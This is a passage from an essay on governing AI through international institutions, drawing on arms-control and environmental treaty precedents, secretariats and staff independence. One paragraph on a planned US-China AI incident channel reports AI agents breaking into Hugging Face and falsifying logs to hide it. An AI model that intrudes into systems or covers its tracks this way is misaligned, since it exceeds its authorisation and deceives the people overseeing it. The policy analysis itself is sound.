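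Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors announced their arrival at least 32 hours ahead but did not name the base they wanted to see until they were in the country. At a missile base they picked one missile. The hosts uncovered its front section but kept each warhead under a shroud to hide the design, and the inspectors counted the shrouded objects and compared the total with the declaration. A single inspection checked very little, but the hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would pick, so a false declaration was risky.

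Disagreements went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which diplomats and technical experts from both countries usually met twice a year in private. Russia complained, for instance, about the way the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted towards the limits. The commission had no neutral chair and no power to rule on a complaint, so it could only help the two sides reach an agreement.

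New START had no secretariat, but both sides had permanent staff. The American inspectors worked for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose predecessor began training inspectors in 1988. Many spoke Russian and knew the bases and procedures from earlier treaties. This supports the premise that maintaining a treaty requires permanent staff, but it also shows that two capable governments can employ that staff themselves.

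### How New START ended

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia said it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection, citing Western travel restrictions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. It postponed a meeting of the commission that November, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States then stopped sending its data. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but American officials could no longer confirm how many warheads Russia had deployed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

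International inspectors would probably not have prevented this. Russia objected to American support for Ukraine and could have closed its bases to an international team just as easily. A neutral staff might have made one pretext harder to use, since a complaint about American visas would have carried less weight against inspectors from Brazil or Switzerland. The staff could also have kept an official record of the last verified numbers.

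Having no neutral staff mattered more in the dispute over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Both governments had good intelligence and a joint commission in which to argue, but other countries had to decide for themselves whom to believe. An international finding might not have changed Russia's behaviour, but those countries would have given it more weight than either government's claims.

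### The G7 and G20

Vabulas and Snidal would expect members of an informal body to act quickly in a crisis and keep sensitive information to themselves. A formal organisation suits states better when they want binding commitments, oversight of one another and routine work over many years.

The G7 mostly fits this pattern. Each member's leader appoints a personal representative, called a sherpa, and the sherpas meet several times a year. All seven governments have people who remember last year's deal, so the group loses less when the chair changes than a summit with new participants would. Following up on promises is harder. At Gleneagles in 2005, leaders and other donors promised to raise annual aid by about $50 billion by 2010. They fell well short, and the public could see by how much because OECD staff had collected aid statistics in a standard format for decades.

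The G20 has a similar system, along with a troika of the previous, current and next hosts. It also gives long-running work to bodies with their own staff. In 2009 its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, in Basel, to monitor the reform of financial regulation, and they later relied on the OECD for rules on corporate tax. The troika works only if the three governments cooperate. The United States boycotted South Africa's summit in November 2025, and Trump said that he would not invite South Africa to the American summit in 2026. That excluded the previous host, which a troika needs for continuity.

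### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. Its roughly 40 members agree on 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and making sure the police can find out who owns a company. The OECD hosts its secretariat in Paris and employs the few dozen officials who work there. Having a secretariat puts FATF slightly outside Vabulas and Snidal's definition, although it is much closer to the G20 than to the OPCW.

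FATF members review each other. A team of prosecutors, bank supervisors and other specialists from several countries reads the reviewed country's laws, then visits, usually for about two weeks, to interview officials and bank staff. The team rates the country on every recommendation and on how well its system works in practice. Secretariat staff train the reviewers, organise the visit and help to keep the ratings consistent. The country comments on a draft, all members debate the result, and FATF publishes it.

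If the weaknesses are serious, members can put the country on a "grey list" and agree on an action plan with it. Banks elsewhere then tend to check its transactions more closely, which makes business slower and more expensive. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan carried out 34 agreed measures between 2018 and 2022 to get off the list. FATF also has a blacklist for the worst cases, such as North Korea.

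FATF's small secretariat gets these results because national officials do most of the work and most of the penalty comes from private banks. An AI body could copy the peer reviews fairly easily, but it would need some equivalent of the banks. FATF's pressure also falls unevenly. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on the transparency of company ownership, but FATF has never put it on the grey list. Banks could hardly treat the issuer of the dollar as a risky customer, and the list might lose American support if it included the United States.

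### When two governments can manage alone

These cases suggest that parties can do without an international secretariat more easily when there are few of them, when each can detect the breaches that matter with its own satellites or intelligence services, and when they want roughly the same thing from the agreement. Each also needs its own permanent staff. New START met all four conditions until relations collapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention has far too many parties for pair-by-pair checking, and most of them could not detect a secret laboratory abroad.

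The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an obvious candidate for the New START model. During Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

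The difference in names may be harmless, since both governments apparently mean the same technology, but the missing definitions could cause more trouble. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. It was still not working in mid-November.

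With only two parties, the channel needs no central office to relay messages, but neither side can detect every incident itself. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, who thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. The victim may notice the intrusion without knowing who caused it. When agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer may know of such an incident long before its own government does, so Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report. They would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other.

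The two sides' interests only partly match. Both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, so each has a reason to warn the other. But a warning may also reveal what a model can do or how a company lost control of it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. New START's negotiators could solve a similar problem with a shroud over a warhead, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for an AI incident report.

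Staff are the easiest part of the channel to supply. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a good model, because someone is always on duty and both sides know the message format. A telephone line without such arrangements can fail when most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

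Two national offices could therefore handle incident warnings, if both governments gave them staff and clear rules. A limit on training frontier models would be much harder to manage this way, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what its chips are computing. Other countries would also have to take the two rivals' word that they were complying.

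## What permanent staffs have kept going

Washington and Moscow could each employ their own treaty specialists, but most of the 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could not. Nor could most parties to the ozone treaty or to the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. International staff do much of the upkeep for these four agreements. The agreements are good evidence of a need for permanent staff only if the staff did things that governments would otherwise have left undone.

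### Nuclear inspectors and a treaty with no secretariat

The IAEA is older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which it is best known. According to NTI's *Treaty Verification*, governments founded it in 1957 as an autonomous organisation within the UN system to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its members approved the first safeguards rules in 1961. In those years, countries that exported reactors, including the United States, often inspected the ones they had supplied. But each exporter could check only its own sales, and during the 1960s the United States passed much of its inspection work to the agency.

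The NPT took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The negotiators did not have to create an inspectorate because the IAEA already had one. Article III obliges every state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains. The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind in force by 30 June 2025.

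The NPT itself has no secretariat. Its parties hold a review conference every five years, and UN officials provide the rooms and documents. In 2010 the parties recommended adding one UN official to support the reviews.

The 2010 conference was also the last to agree on a substantive final document. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over one regional issue, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). In 2022 Russia blocked the text because of passages about its war in Ukraine, and in May 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on how to describe Iran's nuclear programme (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026).

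The 2026 conference lasted four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts, and by the last one he had cut the long passages on Iran to a single paragraph. When that draft also failed, the American delegation tried to have seven paragraphs on improving the review process adopted separately. Russia and China objected, and the parties did not adopt those either, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

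IAEA inspectors kept working through the earlier failures. In 2018, between the first and second, safeguards covered 1,314 sites and 182 states, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. In 2023, the year after the second, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and the agency drew conclusions about 189 states, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 2025, they again spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 sites, but the agency drew conclusions about only 179 states. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, gave the 2025 figures in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

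The fall to 179 probably has more to do with outdated agreements than with fewer inspections. Some states with very little nuclear material still have agreements that follow an old text and limit what inspectors can verify. In 2025 the IAEA said it could no longer draw conclusions about these states.

IAEA inspections have continued even though every review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 2015 onward has failed, because the inspectors take no instructions from the conferences and need no new mandate from them. Each state has signed its safeguards agreement directly with the IAEA, whose own member-state bodies adopt its budget.

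Iran is the main exception. The agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has since readmitted them only to the Bushehr power station. The staff can still state how much highly enriched uranium they can no longer check, 440 kilograms, because Iran had declared it before the attacks. This gave the agency's board a specific complaint when it voted in September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. But the staff cannot update their record without access to the sites, which Grossi said in Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* that remote monitoring cannot replace.

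Inspections could also continue for years while governments lose faith in the treaty they are based on. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty a few weeks later. If other states also withdrew, the agency would lose its right to comprehensive inspections in those countries, however well its staff had worked.

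### A monitoring network for a treaty not yet in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify.

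In 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna without waiting for the nine missing states. It is usually called the CTBTO, after the organisation it is preparing. Its staff have spent nearly thirty years building the treaty's monitoring network, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. They and the host countries had installed 301 of the stations by 30 June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Keeping ageing equipment running is now a large part of the work, and CTBTO (2026) describes it as a central focus of 2025.

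To detect a nuclear test, seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, infrasound detectors register very low-frequency waves in the air, and a fourth group of stations samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Vibrations arrive within minutes and help analysts tell an explosion from an earthquake, but a large chemical explosion can look much the same as a nuclear one. Only radioactive material proves that the blast was nuclear, and it may take weeks to reach a station or never leak out.

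North Korea's six nuclear explosions have each tested the network. When the first device exploded in October 2006, 13 of the network's primary seismic stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.1. The second explosion, in May 2009, measured 4.52, and 23 primary stations recorded it, from Ussuriysk in Russia to Texas. By then the network had grown from 89 seismic stations to 130, according to Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test*. Both the staff's work and the larger explosion contributed to the improvement.

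The network also detected the four later tests, the last in 2017. Confirmation from radioactive gas was less consistent. A station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, no station detected any after the 2009 test, and a station in Japan detected it 55 days after the 2013 test.

CTBTO analysts can also clear a country of suspicion. Social media users claimed that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 had been secret nuclear tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, rejected this in an interview that Rudaw published in April 2026. Few people would have believed a denial from Iran. More people would have believed one from the United States, but it has often had reasons not to disclose what its instruments record.

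A few powerful governments have their own detection systems and would have noticed North Korea's tests without the CTBTO. Most signatories have no comparable systems and would have had to rely on the United States, Russia or China. Through the CTBTO, all signatories receive the same data at the same time.

Small explosions are harder to detect. The network can pick up explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). In late 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny. If he meant tests well below 500 tonnes, the network could not show whether he was right. International inspectors on site might be able to, but signatories cannot demand an inspection until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 some 250 experts from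 more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

In the same interview he said that Russia still operates its 32 monitoring facilities and sends the data to Vienna. The last of them was certified in December 2023, weeks after Russia revoked its ratification. Russia may value the data from the other 305 facilities, or it may want to say that it has only matched the American position. In either case, the staff kept Russia involved in the practical work while its legal commitment weakened.

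The network did not cause the end of regular testing, however. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, before the CTBTO's staff had started work. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested openly, and North Korea did so six times knowing that others would notice. Floyd, in *Less testing was a choice*, concedes that "no treaty sustains itself" and that this one holds because governments keep choosing it. The record shows at most that monitoring makes the choice easier, since a government that refrains from testing can see that its rivals are not conducting large tests either.

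Work on an AI agreement could follow the same order. A treaty on frontier models might wait years for a vote in the US Senate, but a preparatory staff could meanwhile agree on reporting formats and train its first inspectors. This approach might still fail to secure the right to enter a suspected site, which the precedent lacks after thirty years.

### How the ozone treaty's rules became stricter

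The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrial countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Scientists soon concluded that this would not save the ozone layer. The negotiators had expected the science to change and had written two procedures into the text that allowed the parties to respond.

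The Montreal Protocol requires an expert assessment at least every four years. Three panels now do this work, covering the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The third panel matters a good deal in negotiations, because a government is more likely to accept an earlier deadline if engineers from several countries say industry can meet it.

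The other procedure, called adjustment, lets the parties tighten limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers:

1. A party proposes a stricter limit, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all the others at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrial ones.
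3. The new limit binds every party six months after the depositary notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it.

Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol changed the 50 per cent cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they brought the phase-out of the transitional substitutes forward by about ten years. They made all these changes by consensus, although the possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts.

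The staff played a modest part in this. Outside experts write the assessments, usually on their employers' time, and governments make the decisions. The Ozone Secretariat and the host institutions organise the panels, edit and circulate their reports, and present the results to the parties on a fixed date. National scientists were studying the ozone layer long before 1987 and would have continued anyway, but without the treaty's schedule, each government could have waited for a report that suited it.

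This procedure may be more useful to an AI agreement than anything else in the ozone treaty. A limit based on the computing power used to train a model could be out of date before enough parliaments had ratified it. But governments would probably be more reluctant to let a majority bind them on AI. When they tightened the limits on CFCs, chemical companies were already developing substitutes to sell, whereas the United States and China have nothing similar to make up for giving up a more capable model.

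### The missing CFC-11

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Governments reported to the Ozone Secretariat that production was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, but more slowly each year.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They estimated that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, about 25 per cent, and that the most likely source was new production in eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which Chinese foam manufacturers admitted using the gas. In 2019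 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The treaty's bodies took up the matter at once. In November 2018 the parties asked the scientific and technical panels to examine the emissions and their possible causes, and China had to explain itself at successive meetings. Chinese authorities raided factories, destroyed illegal stocks and announced new monitoring stations. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, roughly back to their level before the increase.

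Permanent staff at NOAA, an American agency, and at research groups with long-running measurement programmes discovered the violation. Staff at the Ozone Secretariat did not, because the official figures they had collected were wrong and they had no instruments or inspectors of their own to check them. NOAA had measured the gas for decades, so Montzka could recognise a change in the trend that nobody would have seen in a two-year project.

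The secretariat's figures still mattered, because the atmospheric data looked suspicious only when compared with reported production, which was almost zero. The treaty's regular meetings then let other governments question China without starting a separate diplomatic dispute. China eventually cooperated, and had reason to, because the culprits were small foam producers and their suppliers, whose activities the government had already banned. A state that had ordered the production would have been much harder to persuade.

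### The destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and eight states eventually declared stockpiles totalling about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents to the OPCW. The United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

| State | End of destruction | Declared stockpile, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
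| Albania | July 2007 | 16 |
| India | March 2009 | about 1,000 |
| Syria | January 2016 | about 1,300 |
| Russia | September 2017 | 39,967 |
| United States | July 2023 | about 27,800 |

Iraq, Libya and a country that the OPCW does not name, widely believed to be South Korea, accounted for the rest.

The states that had chemical weapons destroyed them and paid most of the cost. OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running, counted the munitions going in and checked that the agent had been destroyed. The inspections went on for more than twenty years, longer than most of the officials involved spent in their posts.

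The staff also sustained the commitment to destroy chemical weapons when the two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, fell behind. The original deadline was April 2007. Both countries received the longest extension the treaty allowed, to April 2012, and missed that too. In late 2011, over Iran's objection, the conference decided that they must name planned completion dates and report regularly on progress. From then on, the secretariat could compare their timetables with what its inspectors saw at the plants.

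The OPCW does not deserve all the credit for the destruction of the 72,300 tonnes. The United States and Russia had their own reasons to get rid of the weapons, which were old, dangerous to store and of doubtful military value. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect. Foreign governments helped pay for Russia's destruction plants because they feared the weapons would be stolen.

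In 1990 Washington and Moscow signed an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons and inspect each other's work, but it never took effect. The two governments managed nuclear inspections for decades without international staff, but for chemical weapons the OPCW's inspectors did the verification.

The total covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria declared its weapons in 2013 under threat of American military action, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after that date. It is much easier for an inspectorate to confirm that declared weapons are gone than to establish that a government has declared all its weapons.

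### Which organisations survive

Four well-known agreements are a small and flattering sample. Political scientists have assembled larger ones that include the failures.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) studied more than 500 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that over a third no longer existed. Many ended after wars or other global shocks, and young organisations with few members were especially vulnerable. An organisation's work sometimes continues after it closes. When the League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946, it handed its archives, its buildings and several of its technical tasks to the United Nations.

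Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) studied 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 to find out which features of an organisation's design help it survive. They estimated how the risk of ending in any given year varied with an organisation's characteristics. Of the institutional features they tested, only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect, and organisations with large staffs were less likely to end. They argue that a large bureaucracy can cope with outside pressure because its officials have the time and expertise to propose reforms, look for new tasks and find allies among the members, while a few overworked officials struggle to do more than prepare the next meeting.

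That is the most direct statistical support for the premise about permanent staff, but survival is a low standard. Julia Gray (2018) examined what international economic organisations, many of them regional trade bodies, were doing between 1948 and 2013. About 52 per cent were alive and working, about 10 per cent were dead, and the remaining 38 per cent were what she calls zombies. These still held meetings and employed people but made no real progress towards their goals.

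Gray argues that the difference depends largely on the staff. Organisations did better when their secretariats had some freedom to act and could attract capable people. Recruiting was easier in cities where well-qualified officials wanted to live. The choice of headquarters would therefore matter for an AI body, because its recruits could earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

Together, the two studies suggest that having more employees helps an organisation survive, while their ability and freedom matter more to whether it achieves anything. Debre and Dijkstra's method counts a zombie organisation as a survivor, so a large staff may partly predict which organisations merely survive. Gray's evidence comes from trade bodies, and an organisation that inspects weapons may not follow the same pattern.

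### Whether the staff make the difference

All of this evidence is hard to interpret because states decide how many staff an agreement gets. If they hire large staffs only where they already agree, those agreements will do well whatever the staff do. Success can also lead to larger staffs, because members give more work and money to an organisation they find useful. In both cases, large secretariats would be found alongside successful agreements even if the secretariats contributed nothing.

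George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a related objection in 1996, arguing that most treaties ask for little that governments would not have done anyway. They were responding to some scholars who had noted that governments comply with most of their treaties and concluded that good management, such as clear rules and help for states that fall behind, was enough to produce compliance. On this view, a secretariat may have an excellent record because its treaty asks little of governments. The destruction of obsolete chemical weapons fits their argument fairly well, since the two largest owners wanted to get rid of them.

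One way around this problem is to compare different work under the same treaty. The same governments attend the NPT's review conferences and are subject to its safeguards, so general goodwill cannot explain why inspections continued when the conferences failed. The comparison is imperfect because a conference needs consensus among 191 parties on the most divisive questions in nuclear politics, while an inspection needs the cooperation of one government that has already agreed to it. An NPT secretariat would probably not have persuaded the United States and Iran to accept the same paragraph, but it might have saved the seven paragraphs on procedure by preparing them as a separate decision months earlier.

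The test-ban network is better evidence against the idea that staff merely follow agreement among governments. The staff built nearly all of the network even though governments have disagreed about the treaty for thirty years and several of the most important have refused to ratify it. The signatories did agree to keep paying for the network, but that is a much smaller agreement than the treaty needs to take effect.

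Most states belong to both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements. The chemical treaty has more staff and has achieved much more. But governments left the biological treaty without inspectors partly because biological weapons are harder to inspect for, so the difference in results is weak evidence of what a large staff would have achieved there.

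The evidence that permanent staffs make a difference is strongest for tasks that nobody else was doing. Without the IAEA, most countries would have no trustworthy account of their neighbours' nuclear material, and without the CTBTO, most would have no seismic data from a suspected test. The evidence that staff keep governments committed is weaker. France, China and the other nuclear powers stopped testing for their own reasons, and China used its own police to close the CFC-11 factories.

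A staff can also keep an organisation going after the original need has passed. Governments founded the Bank for International Settlements in Basel in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. The payments stopped within about two years. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference recommended closing the bank, but it survived and became the place where central bankers meet and agree on rules for commercial banks. Its survival turned out to be useful, but nobody planned that, and the bank could have become one of Gray's zombies instead. The OPCW faces a milder version of the problem. Now that the declared stockpiles have been destroyed, its staff still inspect the chemical industry and investigate alleged attacks, and members will have to decide how large an organisation those tasks require.

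Governments can guard against this by giving a secretariat a mandate that expires unless they renew it, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention do with its Implementation Support Unit. Members then have to decide regularly whether they still need the staff. But if renewal requires consensus, any one member can close the office by refusing.

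## Independence: what protects a secretariat and how it is lost

A member that can refuse to renew a secretariat's mandate can also put pressure on its staff. A government may want a report softened, an inspector replaced or a director-general removed. The founding rules of most organisations forbid some of this pressure, which gives a secretariat formal independence. Its actual independence also depends on whether other members will defend the staff.

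### How to measure independence

Most theories of how international organisations help states cooperate assume that the organisations have some independence, but for a long time nobody measured it. Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, proposed a method. Drawing on research about domestic and international institutions, they chose several design features that free an organisation from its members, covering how members take decisions, what staff may do on their own initiative and how the organisation settles disputes. They wrote rules for scoring each feature. An organisation scores higher, for example, if a majority can outvote a reluctant member or if its secretariat can propose policies. They tested the measure on regional integration agreements.

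A single score for an organisation's authority can mislead because it combines two kinds of authority. *Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes pooling, in which members accept majority decisions, from delegation, in which they hand tasks to an independent body. An organisation may combine a strong secretariat with a veto for every member, or a weak secretariat with majority voting. Delegation matters more for an inspectorate, because its staff have to reach findings without asking the members first. Bauer and Ege's index covers only the secretariat's formal autonomy.

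All these measures describe rules. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) compared rules with practice in 54 institutions, many of them in development, health and humanitarian aid. He assessed formal independence from their charters and regulations, and actual independence mainly from a survey of officials and the institutions' accounts.

| Feature | Formal independence | Actual independence |
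|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The rules let staff propose policies, draft the budget and plan the governing body's work | Staff do these things in practice |
| Vetoes | The rules allow majority decisions | Members do vote, without waiting for consensus |
| Money | The rules allow income from sources other than states | The accounts show such income |

The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Officials usually had more influence over the agenda than the rules gave them. In almost half the institutions, however, the governing body could decide by majority vote but waited for consensus. Gilardi and Maggetti, in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe a similar gap among national regulators, some of which act independently with little formal protection.

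Legal protections may still matter. Lall's formal score covers agendas, votes and income, but leaves out fixed terms, immunity and the ban on instructions from governments. His sample also doesn't include the IAEA or the OPCW.

Lall argues that an organisation's actual independence comes from its daily work. Partners such as aid groups and research bodies will lobby governments on behalf of staff they rely on, and governments find it hard to control work they cannot easily observe. Institutions that ran field operations tended to score high on actual independence, while those that monitored compliance, usually by collecting governments' own reports, tended to score low. An AI secretariat that only collected such reports would therefore be fairly easy for governments to control. Inspectors in data centres would be harder for distant governments to supervise, though the host government would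 probably watch them closely.

### What the legal rules protect

The League of Nations had no treaty clause to protect its staff from government influence. Its first secretary-general, Eric Drummond, built an international civil service through staff regulations and practice. In 1945 the UN's founders wrote staff independence into Article 100 of the Charter. Under that article, UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

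Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids staff to take instructions from any source outside the agency, including companies as well as governments, and forbids member states to try to influence them. It also forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. An AI agreement could copy this article almost unchanged.

Such clauses are weak because they carry no penalty. When a diplomat phones an official from his own country to ask for a gentler report, the two of them may be the only ones who know. The official may need a job at home in a few years, so he has a reason to keep quiet.

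Some governments have doubted that neutral staff can exist. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN secretary-general with three people, representing the Western, communist and non-aligned states, who would have to agree before acting. Most members opposed the idea because it would have brought the veto into the secretariat. The United States or China might demand a similar arrangement in an AI body, where it would do more damage because each could block findings against itself.

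States can also put pressure on a secretariat through the appointment of its head. The UN General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation, so each permanent member can veto a candidate. In November 1996 fourteen of the Council's fifteen members supported a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but the United States blocked it. The World Trade Organization chooses its head by consensus, so any member can block a candidate. Third World Network reports that the United States dropped its opposition to Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala only after the November 2020 US election. Members of the IAEA and the OPCW can vote on the appointment, so no single state can block a candidate.

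A fixed term protects a director-general only while it lasts. If members can renew the term, the director-general has a reason to avoid offending them as it nears its end. A single, longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive, but members would have to keep a poor manager for longer.

Immunity prevents national courts from hearing cases over officials' work and police from searching their files. AI inspectors would need it, because a company that lost customers after a critical report might otherwise sue them. According to *Extending Autonomy* (2021), governments are wary of granting organisations such freedom and prefer agreements that confine it to their own territory. Immunity also does not protect officials from punishment outside the courts. In 2025 the United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges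 and prosecutors, freezing any assets they held in the US.

The UN Charter requires the secretary-general to hire for competence and integrity while recruiting from as many regions as possible. Secondment, in which a government lends an employee and expects them back, makes it harder for staff to be independent. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official seconded to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States. The UN let his contract expire that December, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice upheld an administrative tribunal's decision in the UN's favour. Other seconded staff could reasonably conclude that they needed their government's goodwill to stay at the UN.

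### The removal of José Bustani

The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the first director-general of the OPCW in May 1997. In May 2000 its members gave him a second four-year term by acclamation, to run until May 2005. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbade him to take instructions from governments and had no clause allowing members to dismiss him.

In February 2002 the American ambassador to the OPCW asked Bustani to resign. The United States accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has long said that Washington really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have led to OPCW inspections there a year before the American invasion. US officials denied this.

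The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) records what followed. On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called for a special session of the full Conference. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

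The Conference also needed a two-thirds majority, but it counted only votes for and against, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the 98 delegations taking part voted to remove him. If abstentions had counted, as they did in the Council, the motion would have failed.

Bustani took his case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that its director-general was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision the tribunal could not review. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that fixed terms help to protect the heads of organisations from political pressure, and that members therefore could not end a term whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after an independent body had given the accused a proper hearing, which Bustani had not received.

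The judges set the dismissal aside in July 2003. They awarded Bustani his pay to the end of his term, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries, but not for his job back. The judges did not examine his allegation that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions, because they could decide the case without doing so.

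The ruling is an important precedent but would probably not deter a determined government. It came 15 months after the vote, when Bustani's successor had been in office for about a year, and the OPCW had to pay the damages. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that a director-general is not only an employee. Members also need a way to remove a leader who runs an organisation badly. A better treaty would list the grounds for removal, guarantee a hearing before an independent panel and count abstentions when calculating the required majority.

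### The IAEA on Iraq and ElBaradei's third term

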